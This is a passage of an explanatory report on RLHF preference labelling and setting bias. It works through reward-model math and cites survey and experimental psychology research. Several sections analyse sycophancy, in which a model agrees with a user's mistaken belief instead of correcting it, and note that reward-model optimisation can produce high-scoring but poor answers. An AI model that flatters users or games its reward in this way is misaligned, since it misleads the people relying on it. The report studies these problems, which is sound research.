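# Human labels and survey answers as training signals for language models: the effect of artificial settings

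## How human labels and survey answers are used to train language models

A label is a judgement that a person records about a piece of text or a language model's answer. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use labels to train and test their models. The most common kind of label is the preference comparison, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The people who do this work are called annotators, and most are paid and follow written instructions.

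Every label comes from a collection setting, a particular combination of task, wording, interface, pay, time and information. The finished model then answers people in quite different circumstances, who ask their own questions and live with the consequences of the replies. If people would have judged differently in those circumstances, the labels contain a setting bias, a systematic difference between the judgement people give in the collection setting and the quantity the developer wants the label to represent.

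### From one comparison to a tuned model

Developers use human labels after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next word of text, much of it from the internet. A pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for making it more reliable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

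"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" includes the sample prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Suppose a customer types this prompt and a model generates two answers. Answer A gives five short, practical suggestions, and answer B gives five longer ones in a warmer tone. An annotator who has never met the customer reads both and picks A. The resulting record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but not the reason for the choice.

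Developers then use many such records to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. To connect these numbers with choices they use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

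Early in training the scores are poor. For each recorded comparison, the training procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's actual choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. The procedure repeatedly adjusts the reward model to lower the average penalty.

In the last step, the language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 of these rounds on about 31,000 prompts, with no person judging the answers. They also reduced the reward as the tuned model moved away from its starting point, because optimising hard against a learned score produces answers that score well without being good. The reduction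 was small. An answer lost about 0.09 points if the tuned model was 100 times more likely to write it than the starting model was.

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the circumstances of the choice. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert says that a single number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture, the interface, and any influence from how the comparison was framed. If the setting biases annotators towards certain answers, that bias raises r for those answers as though they were better, and the tuning step trains the language model to produce more like them.

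### The labelling arrangements behind InstructGPT

InstructGPT is old by the field's standards but still a useful case, because developers normally keep their labelling instructions private. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates first took a four-part screening test. They flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers by quality, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels on each task. The researchers also graded candidates' replies to delicate prompts, with a soft cut-off at 6 out of 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive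 speech. The test therefore favoured people who already tended to agree with the researchers.

In the main task, a contractor saw a prompt and four to nine answers, rated each answer from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice or violent content, and then ranked them all. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality but dropped the tied pairs before training the reward model. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so about 33,000 prompts produced far more comparisons. Because of cost, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each.

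Most of the prompts in the reward model's training set came from customers who had tried OpenAI's models on its website (26,584, compared with 6,623 from the annotators). In an earlier stage of training, annotators wrote good answers for the language model to imitate. Most of the prompts in that stage were the annotators' own (11,295, compared with 1,430 from customers).

OpenAI told its annotators to infer what the author of a prompt wanted and to skip very unclear prompts. Annotators could raise awkward cases with the researchers in a shared chat room. The instructions changed over the project. For the training data, annotators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same person comparing the same two answers could therefore correctly make a different choice under each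 set of instructions.

The procedure worked, as judged by annotators, who preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a particular set of annotators, and that the instructions, the context of a paid job and the identity of the employer had influenced those preferences.

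### What laboratories have added since 2022

Human comparisons are now one training signal among several. When answers can be checked, developers can build comparison pairs automatically, for example by ranking a correct solution to a mathematics problem above an incorrect one, or by using a few lines of code to check whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. For other answers, developers often use another language model as the judge, which saves the cost of collecting human data. Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown. Users of deployed products also give feedback through thumbs-up buttons and occasional side-by-side comparisons.

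Companies also write down the behaviour they want in a document and train their models to follow it. Anthropic published a long constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October of that year. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization first.

Developers still pay people to label data. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which it released in September, that it uses workers from outside platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Lambert describes a small labelling contract, worth about $500,000, as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and expects the buyer to reject more of the early batches while the two sides are still settling what they want.

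Human judgement matters most for questions without a checkable right answer, such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), arguing that intelligence can often substitute for detailed rules in mathematics but does not by itself settle trade-offs between values. People's answers to such questions can probably also vary the most with the setting in which they are asked.

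Researchers use survey answers directly by training a model to predict the answers people gave to questions in a questionnaire or laboratory experiment. Public input can also affect training indirectly, when a developer uses it to revise the written principles it trains its models to follow.

### How labelling differs from use

The customer who wanted ideas for a stale career and the annotator who judged those ideas were in situations that differed in at least eight ways.

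- The question is someone else's. The annotator has to guess what the customer meant, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the guess could miss.
- The annotator has no stake in the result. Bad career advice costs the annotator nothing.
- The task demands a choice, whereas a user can ignore a reply, rephrase the question or leave. Anthropic's early interface used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so an annotator with no opinion still had to lean one way, and Anthropic then reduced even that scale to a plain win or loss for training.
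- Two or more answers stand side by side. A chatbot user normally sees one, and has no rival answer to show what it left out.
- Time is limited, or at least somebody is counting it. OpenAI's labelling screen displayed the total time spent. The customer can come back to the advice a week later.
- The annotator works for pay, in OpenAI's case often as a full-time job. Of the 19 annotators who answered a satisfaction survey, nearly a third found the task repetitive, though most thought the pay fair.
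- Somebody is checking. A candidate who knows that the researchers will compare labels with their own has a reason to ask what the researchers would choose.
- The annotator never learns what happened next. OpenAI at first had annotators mark answers as potentially harmful, then gave this up because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

Not every labelling project has all eight features. In Anthropic's early work, annotators held the conversations themselves, so they asked their own questions, though asking them was their job. A ChatGPT user who is shown two answers has a real question and isn't paid, but is still asked to choose between them side by side.

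Some differences between annotators and ordinary users may improve the labels. An annotator with instructions and enough time may check a fact that a hurried user would accept. Lambert also raises a question, inspired by John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, about whether the person who writes a prompt should label the answers. That person may reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Someone else has less reason to reward flattery that isn't aimed at them. Lambert lists whether workplace labels carry over to end users at all as an open question.

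### What a label may stand for

Whether a setting distorts a label depends on what the label should measure. It could measure what people would do, such as which answer the customer would pick, act on or come back for. It could measure what would benefit them, which here means whether the enthusiasm returned. Or it could measure what they would endorse on reflection, with more information and time to think than the customer or the annotator had.

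These can differ for one person and one prompt. The customer might enjoy the warm answer more but get further with the blunt one, and might decide a year later that both answers were based on the mistaken assumption that the career was worth saving. The distinction predates language models. Lambert cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that choice is not the same as preference, and Albert Hirschman, who pointed out in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker, for example, may wish not to want cigarettes.

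Labelling instructions can mix what benefits users with what people would choose. For the final InstructGPT evaluations, OpenAI defined a helpful answer partly as one that helps the user solve the task, but told annotators to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from an assistant. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) distinguish more clearly between a user's immediate desires and long-term flourishing, and they accept reliance on the model if it is of a kind the person "would endorse on reflection". Neither a quick comparison of two answers nor a record of clicks directly measures what a person would endorse on reflection.

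Who the annotators are is a separate problem from the setting they work in. Among the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Another group might have ranked the answers differently. But even a perfectly representative panel would still be answering other people's questions, for pay, with nothing at stake. The same person might choose differently as an annotator than when asking their own question at home. This report is about that difference within one person, called setting bias.

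Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI checked whether their results depended on which contractors they hired. They hired a second group from the same vendors, without the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. They also trained reward models on ratings from four fifths of their annotators and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the unseen annotators' choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the annotators in the training data. The choice of contractors therefore made little difference, but everyone in both checks was paid to rate answers for a developer, so neither check could show what the same people would have preferred as users.

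## How a difference in setting changes the trained model

Suppose the customer with the stale career writes back, about to resign and wrongly believing that an employer has to take back anyone who has a change of heart. One answer corrects the mistake, and another agrees with the customer and encourages them. An annotator with two minutes and no reason to look up employment law may well pick the encouraging one. The damage depends on how much of that preference comes from the setting and how strongly training then reinforces it.

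A short formula covers both. Write the score that the reward model learns for an answer y as

r(y) = u(y) + b(y)

Here u is the value the label should stand for and b is the setting bias. The developer sees only the sum.

Only the gaps between scores matter, so a bias that raises the scores of all answers to a prompt equally does no harm. The reward changes if an annotator likes agreeable answers a little more, but not if a generous mood makes them like every answer a little more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) points out that only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can move the scores of the two kinds of answer apart.

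### From a biased score to a biased model

The last step of RLHF rewards a language model for high-scoring answers and charges it for moving away from the starting model. For a single prompt, training looks for the probabilities p(y) that maximise

the average of r(y) − β log(p(y) / p0(y))

where p0(y) is the starting model's probability of writing answer y, the average runs over the answers that the tuned model writes, and β is the price of departing from the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this problem has an exact solution. Taking −β outside turns the expression into

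−β × the average of log(p(y) / (p0(y) exp(r(y)/β)))

An average of this kind is smallest when the top and bottom of the fraction are proportional to each other. The best solution is therefore

p(y) = p0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With u + b in place of r, the exponential splits into exp(u/β) times exp(b/β). The bias multiplies an answer's odds by exp(b/β), on top of the effect of the answer's real merit.

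Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of the two answers about resigning. The corrective answer has u = 1 and the agreeable one has u = 0, but the setting adds 1.5 to the agreeable answer, so it scores 1.5 and the corrective answer scores 1.

| β | Factor by which the bias multiplies the odds | Agreeable answer, without the bias | Agreeable answer, with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
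| 1 | 4.5 | 27% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 12% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 million | under 0.01% | 99.3% |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, 62% is also the share of annotators who would pick the agreeable answer. At β = 1, the tuned model gives that answer at the same rate. At β = 0.1, it almost always gives that answer, because training maximises the score rather than reproducing the annotators' split. Korbak and colleagues show that with no penalty, the best solution puts all the probability on the top-scoring answer.

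Raising β is a poor remedy because it weakens u and b equally. At β = 1, even a model trained on unbiased labels gives the customer the wrong answer 27% of the time.

If the setting had added only 0.5 to the agreeable answer's score, the corrective answer would still have scored higher, and at β = 0.1 the model would have written it 99.3% of the time. Hard optimisation corrects for a bias unless the bias is large enough to change the order of the answers, in which case it magnifies it. But a prompt has many possible answers, and even a slight bias can change the order of those that are almost equally good.

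*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a slight bias of this kind. A fifth of the labels come from annotators under strain, who pick a certain type of answer 15 percentage points more often than they otherwise would. Across all labels, this raises the rate at which that type is picked by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, and shifts the difference in reward by about 0.12. At β = 0.1, that shift multiplies the odds of the trained model giving that type of answer by 3.3. The penalty in InstructGPT's training corresponds to a β of about 0.02, which would multiply the odds by about 400.

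These figures describe the ideal end point of training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the change in a real model also depends on its capacity and the training procedure, and their 3 points are illustrative rather than measured. Shapira and colleagues show that tuning changes a model little where it already gives the right answer a high probability. This protection weakens when β is small. If the starting model writes the agreeable answer 1% of the time, the 0.5-point lead raises this to only 1.6% at β = 1, but to 60% at β = 0.1.

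Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict the direction of the effect. They took a set of questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then generated several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the theory predicts, choosing from a larger number of replies made agreement more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less common on the others.

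### Why more labels don't remove a bias

Annotators also make mistakes that favour no particular kind of answer, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button. Suppose that annotators without any setting bias prefer the corrective answer 73% of the time, and that 20% of labels then flip at random. The corrective answer wins 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27%, or 64%, of comparisons. The reward model learns a reward gap of about 0.57 instead of 1, but it still ranks the two answers correctly, and at β = 0.1 the tuned model still writes the corrective one 99.7% of the time. Random errors move each preference closer to 50%, but they don't reverse it unless more than half the labels flip.

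Random flipping left a 64% majority for the right answer, while the 1.5-point bias produced a 62% majority for the wrong one. A developer who checked only how often annotators agreed with one another would see almost no difference between the two kinds of error.

Collecting more labels helps with random error alone. Suppose n annotators each give an answer a numerical score, with independent random errors of typical size s and a shared bias b. The expected squared error of their average is

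b² + s²/n

With b = 0.3 and s = 1, the error is 0.19 with ten annotators and 0.10 with a hundred. With a million it is 0.09, which is b² and the lowest the error can go. Twelve annotators without the bias would do better, at 0.083. But the biased setting can sometimes be the better choice. If realistic labels cost so much that the developer can afford only five, their error is 0.20, compared with 0.10 for a hundred cheap, slightly biased labels.

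The formula assumes that random errors are independent, which is doubtful when annotators share an employer, a schedule and instructions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within a group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent annotators. Nobody has measured this correlation among people who label for RLHF. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material, so it remains a hypothesis that strain shifts preference labels.

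### Carrying labels from one setting to another

A developer who knows that the labels come from an unusual setting might hope to correct for it afterwards. Whether that can work depends on how the two settings differ. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use the term "transportability" for the problem of determining when a result from one population holds in another.

Their simplest example is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York, where people are older. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, doctors can average the effects for each age group in Los Angeles, weighting each by that group's share of New York's population. Statisticians call this reweighting.

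Developers can correct labels the same way when only the mix of situations differs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that annotators prefer the blunter of two answers for 80% of programming questions and 40% of personal ones. If the labelling task contains equal numbers of each, annotators prefer the blunter answer 60% of the time. If 90% of the real product's questions are personal, reweighting lowers that figure to 44%, and the developer learns that most users would prefer the gentler answer.

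Now suppose that people asking about their own lives prefer the blunt answer for only 20% of personal questions. The true figure for the product is then 26%. Reweighting the labels can't produce this figure, because any weighted average of 40% and 80% is between them. The labels record only the annotators' judgement, which differs from the users' judgement of the same questions.

Reweighting can even make an estimate less accurate. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers have recorded language skill instead of age, and skill is related to the treatment's effect only because both are related to age. If New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, the two cities can have the same age distribution but different levels of skill. The Los Angeles result then holds in New York without adjustment, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. Reweighting by prompt length could mislead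 a developer in the same way if users write long prompts when a problem is serious and annotators write them because the instructions ask for detail.

Pearl and Bareinboim therefore ask researchers to draw a diagram of what causes what and to mark every process that may differ between the two settings. Leaving a process unmarked means assuming that it is the same in both. Where the marks are determines which correction, if any, is valid. If every process is marked, nothing learned in one setting can be applied to the other. They complain that researchers writing about external validity mostly list threats to it, which is safer than stating the assumptions that would justify using a result elsewhere. For labels, the crucial assumption is that a person would judge the same prompt and answers the same way in both settings.

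Even among near-identical experiments, differences between the participants explain only part of the variation in results. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies at 65 sites, from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. They used the result at one site to predict the result at another, adjusting for participants' characteristics, such as age, gender, education, income and political views. The adjusted 95% prediction ranges contained the second site's result less than 95% of the time, and sometimes less often than unadjusted ranges did. They also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work programmes in which the mix of participants explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

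Jin and colleagues found that, on a standardised scale, the unexplained difference between two sites was usually no larger than the observed difference between their participants. The observed difference could therefore serve as a rough upper limit on the unexplained one. But they restrict this finding to cases where researchers try to keep the procedure the same and only small deviations occur. It doesn't cover the difference between rating a stranger's question for pay and asking one's own question at home, because those settings differ by design.

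When the setting changes the result, the number of settings matters more than the number of people. In *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) try to predict the effect of small loans in Bosnia and Herzegovina from experiments in six other countries. Interest rates, loan sizes and promotion varied by country, and their model has nine terms for such conditions. Six countries provide only five independent comparisons, fewer than the model's nine terms. More borrowers in each country would make that country's estimate more precise but would add no information about the effect of lending conditions.

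A developer who compares one labelling task with one live product is worse off, because they have a single comparison between settings that differ in at least eight ways. When there are too few comparisons, Boyarsky and colleagues state an assumption about how large each effect could be and report the range of results that remains possible. In their smallest example, two conditions that change together raise an effect by 1.2. If neither can account for more than 1 alone, each accounts for between 0.2 and 1. If the two conditions were pay and time pressure in a labelling task, the developer would know that both matter but not which matters more.

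### When a difference counts as a bias

So far u has stood for the right value, but in practice no one can look that value up. A developer might find that annotators favour the agreeable answer by 0.5, while the same people favour the corrective answer by 1 when they ask about their own resignations. The developer can calculate from these data that the two settings differ by 1.5, but can't tell which one is biased.

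Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this point. Any behaviour is compatible with any set of preferences, given a suitable account of the person's errors. Someone who always picks the agreeable answer may want agreement and be good at getting it, or may want correction and reliably choose badly. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the account with the opposite preferences is about as simple. They conclude that telling preferences from errors requires assumptions about what counts as an error, which observation alone can't supply.

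One way to choose those assumptions is to ask what role the annotators serve. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles, called extension, evidence and authority. An artificial setting affects each differently.

Under extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because OpenAI screened candidate annotators for agreement with its researchers. The value u is then what the designers would have said. Written instructions, checking and the annotator's lack of a personal stake all help to reproduce it. If a user at home reacts differently, that does not prove the labels are biased. Fatigue and haste still bias the labels, because they make annotators depart from the designers' judgement.

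When labels serve as evidence, annotators tell the designers something they don't already know. If the question is a matter of fact, such as whether a medicine's dose is correct, a good setting is one that makes people accurate. A pharmacist with a reference book and an hour to spare is in a much more artificial setting than a worried patient, but gives a better label. If the question is what a community thinks, such as whether a joke is offensive, the setting can do much more damage, because the label should measure how people react outside the labelling task. Any change the task makes to that reaction is a bias.

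In the authority role, annotators act as a kind of small legislature, deciding questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The annotators' standing comes from being a random or representative sample of the public and from the developer's agreement to respect their decision. Their decision can stand even though the setting is artificial, as the decisions of parliaments and juries do. Similarly, a driver who votes for a speed limit and then breaks it has not shown that the vote was mistaken. The employer's influence does undermine this role, because the annotators' decision loses its independent standing if the developer overrules annotators or removes those who disagree with it. Bias here means a fault in the procedure, since there is no prior u for the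 labels to miss.

Coyne finds that real projects mix these roles, often implicitly. OpenAI told its annotators to make sure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but he argues that this instruction didn't make clear whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view. Annotators may therefore have answered different questions, which he suggests could partly explain why they often disagree. He recommends collecting separate labels for each quality. For instance, labels for tone could follow the designers' taste, while a sample of the community could judge offensiveness.

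The resignation example doesn't fit any of the roles well. Evidence is the closest, because whether the correction would help this customer is a matter of fact. But even a conscientious annotator's label is weak evidence of that, because the annotator never meets the customer or learns what happened.

### The case for artificial settings

Artificial settings have advantages, because people who are upset, flattered or in a hurry may choose answers that they would reject the next day. If u stands for what the customer would endorse on reflection, the customer's choices at the moment of use are also biased, and the choices of a calm stranger who knows some employment law may be closer to u. Besides rewarding flattery, people who judge answers to their own prompts may prefer answers that repeat their own mistakes, as Shapira and colleagues conjecture but did not test.

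Real users ask their own questions, so assigning prompts to annotators is artificial, but it also solves a statistical problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe what can go wrong when people judge answers to their own questions. For example, medical experts ask more about specialised topics and prefer detailed, technical answers. A reward model trained on their choices may learn that specialised questions call for jargon, and a patient who asks one will then get an answer written for a doctor. Assigning questions from the same pool at random to experts and lay people removes the correlation between a question's topic and the annotator's taste. The two groups still prefer different answers, so a single score still averages over their preferences.

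These arguments support particular features of a setting, and paid labelling does not always have them. An annotator may be detached from the customer's problem but still lack the time to check the law. The customer also knows things that the prompt leaves out, such as how much money they have in the bank and whether another job is waiting. A labelling task meant to capture considered judgement would have to give annotators those facts and enough time to use them.

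## Studies comparing what people say or do in research with what they do elsewhere

Nobody has settled whether annotators judge answers much as users would, but economists, psychologists and political scientists have studied similar questions for decades. They have compared what people say or do in questionnaires, laboratory games and hypothetical dilemmas with how they actually pay, vote and help others. Some comparisons show close agreement and others almost none.

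### Why the same person gives different answers

One reason for the differences is that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, analysed a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered at random. Converse estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have taken the same side both times.

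Gradual changes of opinion in the two years between surveys didn't seem to explain the differences in people's answers. If opinions had drifted, a person's second answer would have predicted the third better than the first did, but the two predicted it equally well. Converse concluded that on each question some people hold a fixed opinion and most of the rest answer at random. The responses to one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity, fitted this description almost perfectly. Political scientists call the random answers non-attitudes, and researchers have since found them in RLHF data too.

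Six of the 20 people may have an opinion while the other 14 flip coins. About seven of the 14 would then repeat their answer by luck, which, with the six, gives the observed 13. Over three interviews, three or four of the 14 would give the same answer every time and look like people with firm views. A developer who asks annotators to repeat their labels can therefore estimate how many are guessing, but can't tell which ones.

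To check whether bad wording made the answers unstable, Converse looked at people who had raised an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the standard question on that issue were much more stable, so people who cared about the subject could answer the question consistently.

These answers, like other random errors, do limited damage in training. The damage is greater when people without a settled view all base their answers on the same feature of the question. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas by offering people two bets, each worth nine chips on average. The safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

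When people chose between a safer bet and a long shot, they picked each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they asked more for the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* explains that people who set a price seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little, while people who choose pay more attention to the odds. Such reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, which are harder to price.

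The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding. They listed 13 possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, and designed experiments to address them, but the reversals persisted. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets where people repeated the task, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent.

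Preference reversals also occur outside gambling. In a problem about road safety, 67% of people chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that people give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose, partly because a choice based on that attribute is easier to justify. OpenAI's contractors both rated and ranked answers for InstructGPT, and they could in principle have favoured different answers in the two tasks for the same reason.

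Slovic concludes that people facing complex or unfamiliar decisions often have no ready-made preferences and construct them while answering. This makes setting bias harder to define, because the customer reading career advice at home is also constructing a preference. The developer then has to decide which circumstances should shape the judgement. Slovic describes a proposal to design surveys to help people construct preferences, by taking them through each consideration before they give a value.

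Participants also respond to what they think the researcher wants. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, describes asking some acquaintances to do him a favour and then to perform five push-ups. They typically asked "Why?" Others, who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment, typically responded to the same request by asking "Where?"

Orne then looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse it. He gave participants about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches and said he would return eventually. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, with participants still working. In another version, people had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they also continued for hours. Afterwards they said they had assumed it was an endurance test or something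 similar. These were informal trials with three or four people per group, so they illustrate how compliant participants can be but don't measure it.

Orne argued that participants want the study to succeed and look for clues to its purpose. He called these clues demand characteristics. They can come from rumours, the room, the experimenter's manner or the procedure. For instance, participants who take a test before and after a treatment will guess that the researcher expects a change. He suspected that subtle clues had the most influence, because people who notice an obvious one may act against it in an effort to be honest. Asking participants afterwards whether they guessed the purpose is not a reliable check, because neither they nor the researcher wants to discover that the data are unusable.

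Unlike Orne's participants, annotators have written instructions in which the developer openly explains what it wants. But when the instructions don't cover a case, many annotators may make the same guess about what the developer will approve of, such as a longer or more cautious answer.

### How much people overstate what they would pay

Economists have measured the effect of removing real consequences by comparing what people say they would pay with what they actually pay. Suppose one group says it would give an average of £27 to protect a wetland, and a similar group, asked for the money on the spot, gives an average of £20. The £7 difference is the hypothetical bias, and the ratio of stated to actual payment is 1.35.

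*What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) combined the results of 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three on average when payment was hypothetical. Across 83 comparisons from 28 studies that used the same method for hypothetical and real payment, the median ratio of hypothetical to real values was only 1.35, though a few ratios were far higher. A few extreme results can raise the average far above the typical ratio. For example, the ratios 1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.5 and 10 have a median of 1.35 and an average of about 3.

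The bias is smaller still for ordinary consumer goods. Schmidt and Bijmolt, in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, estimate it at 21% on average, so people who would actually pay £100 for something say they would pay £121. The bias is larger for expensive products and specialty goods.

That variation matters more for training than the average does. Suppose people would really pay £50 for an ordinary saucepan and £48 for a specialist knife, but overstate the saucepan by 10% and the knife by 30%. They will say £55 for the saucepan and about £62 for the knife, which reverses the order. Ambitious career advice may likewise be overrated more than cautious advice when the person judging it won't have to follow it.

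The evidence conflicts on whether asking people for choices instead of amounts reduces hypothetical bias. In the 28 studies, choice-based methods were associated with a smaller bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt found the opposite for consumer goods: indirect methods overstated real payments more than direct questions did. Indirect methods typically infer a price from people's choices among products. A developer therefore can't assume that preference comparisons avoid hypothetical bias just because they ask for a choice.

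Better survey design can reduce hypothetical bias. Loomis (2014) reviews ways to do this, including asking people afterwards how certain they are of their answers. Researchers can use the replies to adjust stated payments downwards, in some cases until they match actual cash contributions. Little (2012) describes a distinction between surveys that respondents believe could influence a real decision and surveys they believe will change nothing. Economists who make this distinction object to calling both kinds hypothetical.

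By that standard, labelling is partly consequential. An annotator loses nothing by choosing badly, but the choice influences a model that many people may use, and an annotator who knows this may take more care.

### Imaginary and real moral choices

Researchers can usually predict the direction of the error in studies of payments, because people say they would pay more when they don't have to hand over the money. The direction is harder to predict for moral choices. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested a version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a person can save several people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one. Psychologists have long used answers to such problems to study moral judgement.

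In the laboratory at Ghent University, each student saw a cage with five mice, a cage with one mouse, and an electroshock machine connected to both. The experimenter said that after 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The students learned afterwards that no mouse had received a shock. Another group of students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

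Of the 83 students who imagined the dilemma, 34% declined to press the button, compared with 16% of the 192 who faced real mice. According to one influential theory, emotion makes people reluctant to cause harm directly, so more people should have refused in front of live animals. Bostyn and colleagues could only speculate about why the opposite happened. One possibility they mention is that people care more about appearing virtuous when they answer hypothetical questions.

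The students had also rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was to sacrifice one person to save many in ten traditional dilemmas. With each extra point, the odds that a student would redirect the imaginary shock roughly doubled. For the real shock, the odds rose by an estimated 35%, which could easily have been chance. Students who found such sacrifices more acceptable did, however, have fewer doubts and less discomfort about the real decision.

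The comparison has weaknesses. Students in the real version were on average 55% sure that no shock would be given, although only 12 said they were certain, and excluding the sceptics did not change the results. Evans and Brandt later pointed out that the study had not shown a reliable difference between the two predictions. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), Bostyn and Roets agreed that their sample was too small to settle that question. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford noted that they had made such comparisons earlier. Their experiments included decisions about charitable meals for children, which involved withholding a benefit rather than inflicting pain.

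*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a larger follow-up, found that answers to imaginary dilemmas were more predictive of real choices. Across two studies, 794 participants decided whether two people would receive real, painful electric shocks or a third person would receive one instead. According to its abstract, answers to traditional dilemmas moderately predicted these choices. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, an article for general readers.

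The participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more equally. Some also said that suffering in company was easier than suffering alone, which the usual question about how many people are hurt leaves out. Labelers who judge a single reply without the history behind it may miss considerations like these. For example, a blunt answer may suit someone who has asked for advice once but be unkind to someone who has already heard the same criticism from three friends.

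### The dispute over laboratory games

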